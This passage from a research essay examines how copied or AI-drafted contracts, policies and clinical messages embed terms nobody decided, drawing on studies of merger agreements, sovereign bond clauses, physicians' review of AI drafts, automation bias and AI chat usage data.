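The usual problem with copied text is that it records a decision made in circumstances that have since changed, whereas with generated text, there may never have been a decision. The approach Berdahl and colleagues used works for both. They compared the text with what people actually did, regardless of where the words came from. Doing that for 180 visits took 12 observers and about a year of data collection. For a policy or a contract, a researcher would have to record the discussions that led up to the document, and sometimes there are none.

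## Studies of contracts: clauses reused without a decision

Researchers rarely get to watch a contract negotiation, so most of them work from the signed documents.

### How merger agreements descend from earlier deals

In a merger, the buyer's lawyers by convention choose the *precedent*, the earlier agreement they will adapt. The seller's lawyers may propose changes to the resulting draft, but by etiquette they don't replace it. Old names and dates are easy to find, but lawyers can easily leave in passages that look generic but were written for the earlier deal.

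Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, traced this process through 12,407 agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1994 and 2014. A program compared about 77 million pairs of agreements and counted the word insertions and deletions needed to turn one agreement in each pair into the other. Even heavily edited copies usually kept enough of the source agreement's odd phrasing for the program to identify the source.

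The resulting family trees suggest that lawyers mostly choose precedents they already know. In 1,488 of 2,791 deals, the buyer's law firm had also represented the buyer in the precedent deal. Outside banking, only 28% of precedents came from the same industry. The American Bar Association spent more than 15 years on a model merger agreement, with contributions from hundreds of lawyers, but only one agreement in the collection appeared to be more than a 50% match.

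Lawyers also change much of the text. The typical agreement differed from its precedent by about 22,000 inserted or deleted words, in a document of about 27,000. Anderson and Manns think much of this editing is cosmetic, partly because agreements for the same repeat buyer are usually over 70% alike. That is plausible, but their program doesn't distinguish replacing "shall" with "will" from changing a deadline. Word counts are therefore as poor a measure of decisions here as in medical notes. A heavily edited agreement can still contain a clause nobody considered, and Anderson and Manns report that lawyers inadvertently keep details from earlier deals.

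### A clause that few people could explain

The *pari passu* ("in equal step") clause appears in sovereign bonds, which governments sell to borrow money. The traditional version promises that the bonds will rank equally with the country's other unsecured foreign debt. If a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank share what is left. But nobody can liquidate a country, so it is unclear what the promise adds. Yet the clause has been standard since at least the late nineteenth century.

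For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott (2013) examined more than 1,000 sovereign debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners. The vast majority of the practitioners believed that the pari passu clause made little or no sense for a country. Some thought it came from a time when governments promised particular lenders a share of their tax revenue. Others suspected that lawyers in the 1980s had copied it from corporate documents without realizing that it didn't fit. The book's first chapter opens with a lawyer describing software that lets a junior colleague enter a few facts about a deal and get a contract in three and a half minutes. The lawyer explains, "No one pays that much attention to the minute details like this."

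A junior lawyer who doesn't know why such a clause is there can't tell whether removing it would hurt the client. In 1916 Paul Cravath, a leading New York lawyer, warned against rejecting a provision just because the lawyer can't think at the moment how it might become useful. This is sensible advice for a single deal, but if lawyers follow it for a century, the clause can stay in contracts after everyone who understood it is gone.

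Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, describe how a clause can lose its meaning through repetition. Lawyers include it by rote because contracts of that kind always have it, and no court or industry body confirms what it does. Drafters make this worse through "encrustation", adding jargon and small variations that look deliberate. By 2011, for example, some pari passu clauses promised equal rank, while others added "in right of payment".

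A few investors saw an opportunity in this. One was Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that held Peruvian debt and had refused reduced terms. In 2000 it argued in a Brussels court that the clause barred Peru from paying the creditors who had accepted those terms unless it also paid Elliott a proportional share. The judge, who had heard only Elliott's side, blocked the payments. Gulati and Scott found that more than 90% of the contracts issued afterward showed no attempt to clarify the clause. In December 2011 a federal court in New York adopted a similar reading against Argentina, whose bonds contained the words "in right of payment". Many in the market thought the court was wrong.

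Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, used the Argentine ruling to test whether anyone had chosen the differences in wording. They followed 691 bond offerings by 90 governments from June 2011 to December 2016, all under foreign law, usually New York's or England's. If governments had picked their versions deliberately, those with the "payment" wording should have adjusted it to restore the risk they had intended, and the others should have left theirs alone. Instead, governments with different versions moved toward the oldest one.

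| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Equal rank "in right of payment" | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Any version with an exception for mandatory local law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

(A version that expressly promised proportional payment made up 1% of offerings over the whole period.)

Before October 2014, only three governments changed the clause's core wording, while governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause. Lawyers, officials and government debt managers discussed the problem at three meetings that month, and changes then became much more common.

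One objection is that the governments were following the International Monetary Fund, which favored the oldest version and published reports on who had adopted it. Choi and colleagues reply that 12 governments dropped the local-law exception, which had protected them from investors like Elliott. They argue that the IMF had no reason to want that, though they concede that it may simply have wanted everybody to use the same clause. Two of the three researchers had also organized one of the October meetings, which may have helped cause the change they were studying. Still, governments that had chosen their wording carefully would probably not have given it up so readily.

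The delay after 2011 is weaker evidence of inattention. By then lawyers knew about the ruling, and those Choi and colleagues interviewed said they waited because a higher court might correct the mistake, new wording might cast doubt on a country's older bonds, and nobody wanted to be the first to depart from the standard. A less respectable reason was that the officials and bankers selling a bond would probably have moved on before any default. Whatever their reasons, these lawyers decided to leave the clause alone. The silent fill came earlier, when lawyers copied a promise or added the word "payment" without settling what it should do.

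### When reuse is a reasonable choice

Anderson and Manns want lawyers to reuse more text. If every firm used the same merger form, lawyers could read agreements faster, and a court ruling on one clause would clarify it for everyone. Much of the derivatives market already uses a single master agreement this way. A lawyer who rewrites a well-tested clause only to improve its style gives up that certainty, so keeping the clause can be the right choice even if the lawyer spends no time on it.

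Lawyers can also change standard clauses quickly when they understand them. After the Brussels ruling, the sovereign bond market rewrote its voting rules in about two and a half years, so that a large majority of creditors could change a bond's terms for everyone. The new rules ran to several pages, whereas fixing the pari passu clause would have meant deleting or explaining a few lines. Choi and colleagues suspect the voting rules changed quickly because people knew what they meant, although they admit the comparison is imperfect because the clauses serve different purposes. Jennejohn's *Contractual Evolution* tracked newer provisions, such as pandemic terms, through more than 2,000 merger agreements and found no single pattern of change. The pari passu clause is therefore an extreme case and a poor basis for estimating how much of an ordinary contract is reused without a decision.

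Negotiators of leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt) separate the terms that are open to negotiation from those they borrow from an earlier contract. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed 20 lawyers, investors and other specialists about how they negotiate. One side circulates a "grid", a table of roughly 100 terms with a proposed value for each. The terms include the interest rate and the length of the loan, as well as finer points such as how much extra interest the borrower can offer new lenders before it has to raise the rate for the original ones. The grid also names the earlier contract that will supply all the other terms.

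Most people in such a deal never think about most of the clauses. One investor told Buccola and Hoffman that there is no time to really think about the document. But the negotiators know which terms are open to negotiation, which earlier contract the rest will come from and whom to ask about it. They have decided to accept that contract's wording as a whole.

Reusing a standard term is reasonable if somebody with the authority to accept it knows it is standard and can find out what it does. Otherwise, it is a silent fill. Nobody has to deliberate over each sentence. The loan negotiators meet this test for most of their boilerplate, but the lawyers who first copied the pari passu clause into government bonds probably did not. A clinic manager who asks an AI assistant for "a standard contract" has no grid or named precedent, and so may not know which terms came from the request and which from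 the model.

### AI drafts compared with lawyers' drafts

*Merger Agreements are Too Long* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) argues that AI-assisted tools let deal lawyers combine several precedents into "Frankenstein drafts" very quickly, and that this process nearly always adds text and almost never removes any.

The most direct comparison with human drafters is LegalBenchmarks.ai's September 2025 study, an industry project rather than academic research. Ambrogi (2025), in *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study*, names five researchers, with legal technology experts as advisers. They compared AI tools with experienced lawyers on reliability, usefulness and how well the software supported the work (Artificial Lawyer, *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers*, 2025). The researchers say there is rarely one correct draft, so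 they turned subjective judgments of quality into scores (quoted in beSpacific, *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting*).

Artificial Lawyer reports that the human drafts were reliable in 56.7% of tasks. Decoder.ca's *Study Finds AI Surpasses Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025) gives 70% for lawyers and 73.3% for the best AI system. The 56.7% is probably the lawyers' average and the 70% the best lawyer's score. All three percentages would fit a set of 30 tasks, and if there were 30, the best system beat the best lawyer by one task. The lawyers took 12 minutes on average, much less than most would spend on an important contract. None of the three criteria separately measures how a drafter handled a price or deadline missing from the instructions.

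Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, looked more closely at the faults in AI-drafted clauses, but without human drafts for comparison. They had four small, inexpensive models write 8,956 clauses of 22 types, including indemnities, warranties and limits on liability. Three models acting as judges each scored the severity of a clause's faults on nine dimensions, then ranked the other judges' assessments. The top-ranked assessment became the result. People checked about a tenth of the clauses. A clause's overall grade was its worst score on any dimension, so good grammar could not make up for an unenforceable term.

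Of the clauses, 23.9% were "production-ready", 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% had problems that might make them unenforceable. The best of the four models produced production-ready clauses 42.6% of the time, and stronger models would presumably do better. One flawed clause limited a provider's liability to the fees paid, without exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property.

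The scoring dimensions include completeness and a fair allocation of risk, but not whether the model set a commercial term on its own. A judge looking for production-ready text might even mark down a draft that left the amount blank for the client to decide, so the scoring could reward filling in the amount without flagging it.

Arbel and Hoffman come closest to measuring how people and models deal with a missing term. In their first experiment, which used three contracts, experienced lawyers identified 59% of the hidden terms and the models identified 88%. But the task was to guess what the parties had agreed, so it doesn't show whether either group would have marked the term as a guess when drafting a contract.

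Nobody appears to have compared how well AI systems and lawyers notice and mark commercial terms that their instructions leave out. Scoring them would be difficult partly because it requires a standard. In Stanford Law School's podcast *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a contracts teacher points out that even academics don't agree on what a good contract is, including which risks it should address and who should bear them.

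### A liability cap with no amount

Suppose a clinic is buying scheduling software for $60,000 a year. The manager asks an AI assistant for a contract that "caps the vendor's liability" but doesn't specify an amount. A year after both sides sign, the vendor breaches the contract and the clinic loses $400,000. The clinic can prove the loss, and the vendor could have foreseen it.

Foreseeability matters because contract law limits damages to foreseeable losses, a rule students learn from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consequential Damages Clauses* that this rule is a default, and that sophisticated parties contract around it to get the risks they want. A liability cap is one way to do this. The table shows the likely results under general US contract law, although states differ and courts may refuse to apply a cap to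 fraud or deliberate wrongdoing.

| What the draft contains | Likely effect if both sides sign it unchanged | What the clinic recovers |
|---|---|---|
| "The vendor's total liability will not exceed $[____]." | The cap has no amount. A court would probably disregard it, unless there is evidence of a figure the parties had agreed on. | Probably $400,000 |
| "The vendor's total liability will not exceed the fees paid in the previous twelve months." | The cap binds both sides, whether or not anyone thought about it. | $60,000 |
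| "The vendor's total liability will not exceed $60,000 [assumed: one year's fees; parties to confirm]." | The two sides can argue over whether they agreed on the figure or left it open. | $60,000 or $400,000, after a dispute |

The blank is the easiest of the three to notice before signing. If everybody misses it, the vendor bears most of the risk, because its liability may have no cap. A court might try to supply the amount, as judges sometimes do when a contract has gaps. Arbel and Hoffman propose that judges could weigh a model's prediction as evidence of what the parties would have agreed. A model would quite possibly predict the market figure of one year's fees, so the vendor could end up with that cap anyway.

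The market-standard clause is the most certain in court and the easiest to overlook. Courts generally presume that commercial parties chose their words with care, so the clinic would have trouble arguing that nobody had chosen the cap. A cap of one year's fees may be common, but it favors one side, and in this case the term, written by the clinic's own assistant, cost the clinic $340,000. The clinic might have accepted the cap in exchange for a lower price, or asked for a higher limit on losses from leaked patient records, but it couldn't do either if its owners didn't know the cap was negotiable.

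The flagged figure gives the owners that chance, as long as somebody resolves the note before signing. If the note stays in the signed contract, it becomes evidence that the parties had not decided. A note in a margin comment might disappear when somebody exports a clean copy, and the $60,000 would then look like a figure both sides had agreed to.

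## Experiments on reviewers: missed errors and the effect of polish

In the software contract, much depended on whether someone noticed the liability cap before signing. Planted-error studies measure how often reviewers catch errors inserted on purpose. Most of these errors have a right answer, such as the correct spelling of a drug name, but some of the medical examples resemble choices that nobody made.

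### Physicians editing AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

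- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. For each error, between 35% and 45% sent the faulty draft without changing a word. Only one physician fixed all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

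These figures also show that an edit is poor evidence of a real review. Seven to nine physicians left each faulty draft untouched, so at least four others must have edited it without addressing the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have counted those four physicians' drafts too.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also unreliable. All but one had sent at least one reply with a serious error, but in a survey after the task, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% considered them safe and 70% considered them accurate.

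Of the four replies, the one about stomach viruses comes closest to a silent fill. Somebody had to decide how urgently the child needed care, and the draft settled this by treating the illness as routine. Only five physicians objected. The researchers could score this decision because it had a medically right answer, unlike the choice of a clinic's retention period.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how much the drafts contributed to the missed diagnosis. A physician writing from scratch might have missed it too. The study is also small, with only one example of each error, and people may be less careful with simulated patients than with real ones. But a miss rate of two thirds is so high that review would probably be unreliable even if physicians were considerably more careful with real patients.

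Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, compared replies written with and without a draft. In 2023, six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital answered messages from fictitious cancer patients as they normally would. They then edited drafts by GPT-4, a model now long out of date, until the replies were clinically acceptable. Each physician handled 26 messages in both ways.

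| | Physicians' own replies | GPT-4 drafts | Drafts after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between physicians on clinical content (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The team sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as patient education and instructions to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from that in the drafts, but clearly different from that in the replies physicians had written themselves. Compared with the physicians' own replies, the drafts contained more education and self-care advice, and were less likely to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to describe what the clinician would do next. The physicians had apparently accepted the drafts' recommendations about what to do, as well as their wording.

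The edited replies weren't necessarily worse. A 34-word message leaves out much that a patient might want to know, and the higher agreement could mean that patients received more consistent advice. The instruction to make the draft "acceptable" also gave the physicians little reason to rewrite it into what they would have said. However, the same physicians judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged or miscommunicated the urgency of the case, like the blood clot and ketoacidosis replies in the later study.

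### Missing information and legal drafts

A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page but has to think of a missing warning without any prompt from the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several results on how often people notice omissions.

| Reviewers | What was missing | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 primary care physicians | Clinically important content in patient messages | About a quarter to a third |
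| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Information from the source | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Words whose absence a reader can detect from the report itself | 61.8% on average (range 42% to 92%) |

The reviewers did better when the source or the surrounding text gave them something to compare, though the tasks are too different to rank strictly. The primary care physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so this small study gives no evidence that omissions are especially hard for people to catch.

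Language models are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single fault. The judges' scores distinguished the two notes 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

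For legal drafts, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that this limits what any review can achieve. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database. If the draft omits a controlling case, nothing in the text points to it, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it. A silent fill is visible in the text, like a fabricated citation, but to catch it the reviewer has to know what the client decided, which no legal database contains.

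Most recent planted-error studies of legal documents have also used AI reviewers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, which could search for the cases, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines hits and false alarms, was only 55.0%, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were false. The team also found more than 1,000 real filings with fabricated citations. People submitted all of these filings, but the count doesn't show how many of those people had checked the citations.

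Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by having a model list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, but the idea could apply to human review. Before reading the draft policy, the clinic's medical director could list the decisions that a retention policy needs, then ask who made each of them.

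### The same content with a different finish

The drafts in all of these studies were fluent, so the studies don't show whether fluency made the faults harder to see. Testing that requires comparing two versions of a draft with the same content but different levels of polish.

Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, tested something close to this with pictures. They made three images from one computer model of a building: a precise line plot, a shaded image and one that looked like a pencil sketch. They sent a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students, and 54 returned it. The main results come from the respondents who regularly used design software.

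| Response | Sketch | Line plot | Shaded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would show it to a client as a first draft | 53% | 33% | 22% |
| Would use it for the final presentation | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Would mark changes directly on the image | 69% | – | 33% |

(Respondents could choose more than one image for a first draft.)

People who preferred the sketch for a first draft said it showed that the design was preliminary and did not draw attention to undecided details. A visible gap should have the same effect. Respondents also rated the sketch best at stimulating discussion and active changes. But the line plot was the clearest and easiest to understand, so a rough finish also has a drawback.

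The study measured impressions and what people said they would do. The architects did not look for errors, and each saw all three images side by side, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. The images may also have differed in more than finish. Schumann and colleagues point out that the line plot shows exactly where edges meet, while a sketch leaves room for interpretation. The sketch may have invited changes because it looked unfinished or because it committed the designer to less. For contracts and policies, a rough font might help if the look alone matters, but the draft needs real gaps if people respond to the missing detail.

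Psychologists have also found that people are somewhat more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to read. That research measures belief, usually in single factual statements. A lawyer with a duty to check a contract may behave differently from someone judging trivia, and believing that a ten-year retention period is normal is different from failing to notice that someone has to choose it.

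Highlighting uncertain passages could offset the effect of polish if the highlights fall in the right places, but a model's own confidence can be a misleading guide to where they belong. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law and recorded each system's stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence passages would have missed all of those errors.

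Confidence is even less useful for finding open decisions. A model might assign high confidence to ten years being a common retention period, and be correct, even though the clinic's owners haven't chosen a period. To reveal such open decisions, the software would have to mark any text that didn't come from the user's request or a named source, however likely the text was. An experiment on these highlights should count the open decisions that reviewers notice. It should not rely on whether reviewers like the display, since the physicians in the patient message study liked their drafts very much.

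In earlier research that Fox and colleagues describe, language models compared an original document with an edited copy. They were good at finding insertions and much worse at finding deletions, but they improved when the researchers put placeholders where text had been removed. This research measured detection directly, but in models rather than people. The placeholders in some AI-drafted police reports come closer to testing this with people, and a later section covers them.

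### Possible causes

A reviewer could pass a faulty draft for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, telling reviewers that the software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for someone who has only two minutes to read the text.

The clearest experiment on automation bias used a single piece of advice rather than a full document. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

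| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice. The table doesn't show how they would have done without advice, so the drop in accuracy from good advice to bad combines the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice.

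A warning may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Neither experiment involved polished prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

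Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal they see, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. It is a good explanation for why physicians who had disagreed with each other wrote similar replies to the cancer messages once they started from the same draft. Chen and colleagues suggest both anchoring and automation bias, or trust in a machine, as explanations. They masked the physicians to the source of the messages. If the masking covered the drafts too, automation bias is less likely, although a reply five times the usual length may have been easy to recognize as a machine's. A cleaner test would give two groups the same draft and tell only one that a machine wrote it. If both groups stayed equally close to it, removing the AI label would not help, and reviewers might need to write down their own answer before seeing the draft.

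One possible explanation is that readers still take polish as evidence of hard work, even though AI has made it easy to produce. None of the experiments described here varied how much work reviewers thought had gone into a text. The explanation fits the patient message study poorly, because the physicians knew AI had drafted the replies and had little reason to credit anyone with careful work. It is more plausible when a document goes to someone who doesn't know how it was made, such as a clinic owner who receives the manager's three clean pages.

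A trial at the University of Minnesota gives some indirect evidence about time pressure. Four law professors had about 100 law students write legal memos, half of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start. In the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to revise an earlier memo with the model's help. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases. The professors advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when tired. That sounds sensible, but no group had more time for the revision, so the trial can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of letting a model rewrite finished work. The AI revisions also tended to narrow the gap between strong and weak memos, which could happen without time pressure.

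**Rare targets.** People who search for something that seldom appears often miss it when it does. The standard experiments use images, such as X-rays of luggage that occasionally contain a weapon. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes research in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting one rose sharply, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

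In the same analysis, neither professional experience nor time limits significantly changed the size of the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was mixing in short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Inattention also causes misses, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that it accounts for most of them.

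This effect may not carry over to documents, because reading a contract is quite different from looking for a shape in an image. The effect is also larger when people learn after every image whether they were right, while someone who approves a policy may wait years to find out. In some experiments without such feedback, the shift disappeared. In related tasks where people sort items into categories, they even became more willing to report the rare kind.

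Errors in the patient messages were fairly common, so rarity also explains little of why the physicians missed most of them. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty (22%), whereas most of the rare-target experiments used rates between 2% and 5%. A session of 18 messages is also short, which is further reason to doubt Biro and colleagues' suggestion that the physicians' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were good.

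### Fewer errors and less checking

As AI drafts improve, reviewers have less reason to check each one. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, observed a similar pattern in people who flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated system for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. When the system was highly reliable, their monitoring got worse as they gained experience.

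*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that checking less can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose that a serious error, if the draft has one, takes 5 minutes to find on average. Fixing it takes 10 minutes, but it wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. The model assumes that the chance of having missed the error falls exponentially with checking time, to *e* to the power of –*V*/5 after *V* minutes.

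Catching the error saves 590 minutes, so another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance of an undetected error in the draft is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer checks until the chance falls to that level, or doesn't check at all if it starts below it. The table shows the results of this rule for three error rates.

| Drafts with a serious error | Time spent checking each draft | Share of the errors caught | Drafts that still have an error afterward |
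|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors, and the same number still get through. The better model saves eight minutes per draft but does not make the finished documents more accurate. They become more accurate only when errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that review has become careless or that more errors reach patients and clients.

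The reviewer in this example knows the true error rate. A reviewer who believes that 1% of the drafts have an error when 10% do will spend less than a minute on each and let 8.5% through with an error. Lijo tested this effect on an AI reviewer that checked figures in financial briefs. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate ten times too low, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The test shows that understating the error rate can make a reviewer check less and miss more errors, but people may not adjust their checking as the AI did.

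Some evidence suggests that people see less to edit in drafts from newer AI systems. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital software company Epic scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to spend clearly less effort editing them. That expectation may be justified, since better drafts need fewer changes. The study did not measure editing time or establish whether the replies were safe.

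Lijo's calculation also assumes that the reviewer can recognize an error after finding it and that better models make fewer errors. Silent fills may not become rarer as models improve. A more capable model will get the state's five-year minimum right more often, but it still can't know a period the owners haven't chosen. If the medical director checks the legal citations in twenty drafts and they are all correct, she has good reason to trust the next citation, but she has learned little about whether anybody chose the number in the following sentence. She may well read both with the same confidence.

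### When a draft improved the result

Working from an AI draft often makes people better at the task. In the Minnesota trial, students who used AI from the start wrote better memos in the first task and finished faster. They also did better on a later memo that both groups wrote without AI. The professors had expected early use to weaken the students' understanding of the law, but it did not. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested law students with two newer kinds of AI tool and also found substantial improvements. One of the tools, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, improved the students' work without adding invented material.

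Radiology has similar results. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions changed whether the diagnosis was right in 25.6% of cases, and 81% of those changes were for the better. In the rest, nearly 5% of all cases, radiologists went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. By these figures, the share of correct diagnoses rose from about 77% to 93%.

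This doesn't necessarily conflict with the mammogram experiment, where Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. An experiment with many planted errors measures what happens when advice fails, which a radiologist needs to know when deciding how closely to check the software. One with a good model and ordinary cases measures the overall benefit, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use it.

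Whole drafts can help too. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from an AI draft produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own for the same patients (4.36 against 4.12 on the study's quality scale). A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised every report before the hospital used it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a nonrandomized study of AI drafts in clinical use, found that radiologists documented findings more efficiently without a loss of quality.

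These studies scored accuracy or overall quality, so scores could improve even if the AI made more choices without flagging them. A legal memo can be clearer and better organized and still adopt a strategy the client never discussed. This is less of a problem in radiology, because the main judgment is usually about what the image shows, which doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice software in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. That is far better than the primary care physicians did with AI-drafted messages. Part of the reason may be how the errors look. Speech recognition often substitutes a similar-sounding word that makes no sense in the sentence, so a reader notices it. The advice about stomach viruses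 made sense as a reply to a worried parent, and a physician had to go back to the child's symptoms to see that it was wrong.

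## AI drafts in daily use: clinical notes, patient messages and chat conversations

Researchers who study AI drafts in daily use can see what people ask for, what they change and sometimes how long they take. They have to infer from this how carefully people checked, because nobody has planted errors in the drafts or kept a list of the right answers.

### Chats that produce documents

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. An AI model checked each conversation for 11 behaviors that Anthropic treats as signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, program or interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the other 8,621.

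| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People who wanted a finished product gave more instructions and questioned the result less. The biggest drop was in identifying missing context. That behavior is the closest to finding an open decision, because a user who notices that Claude lacked some information has found a place where it may have guessed.

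The drop is more surprising because, across the whole sample, users who kept refining their work were four times as likely to identify missing context as those who didn't, and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Users refined artifacts more than other work, so one would expect them to question artifacts more too.

Anthropic offers three explanations. The output may look so polished that users see no need to question it. The tasks may depend less on facts, as when someone designs a screen layout instead of analyzing a legal problem. Or users may check the work outside the chat by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague. Another possibility is that people who specify more at the start leave Claude fewer gaps to fill, so they have less missing context to point out.

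The data can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic only recorded which behaviors occurred together. People chose their own tasks, and those who asked for a document may have differed from other users in many ways. Anthropic also combined documents with code. Checking outside the chat is a good explanation for code, since a faulty program often fails when someone runs it. But nothing similar happens when a retention policy states a number of years that nobody chose, so separate figures for documents would be more informative.

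Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample also leaves out people like the clinic manager who asks for a policy and copies the first answer. The users in the sample may therefore well have questioned Claude more than users in general do. But people can also compare an answer with what they already know without typing anything, and the index would not count that.

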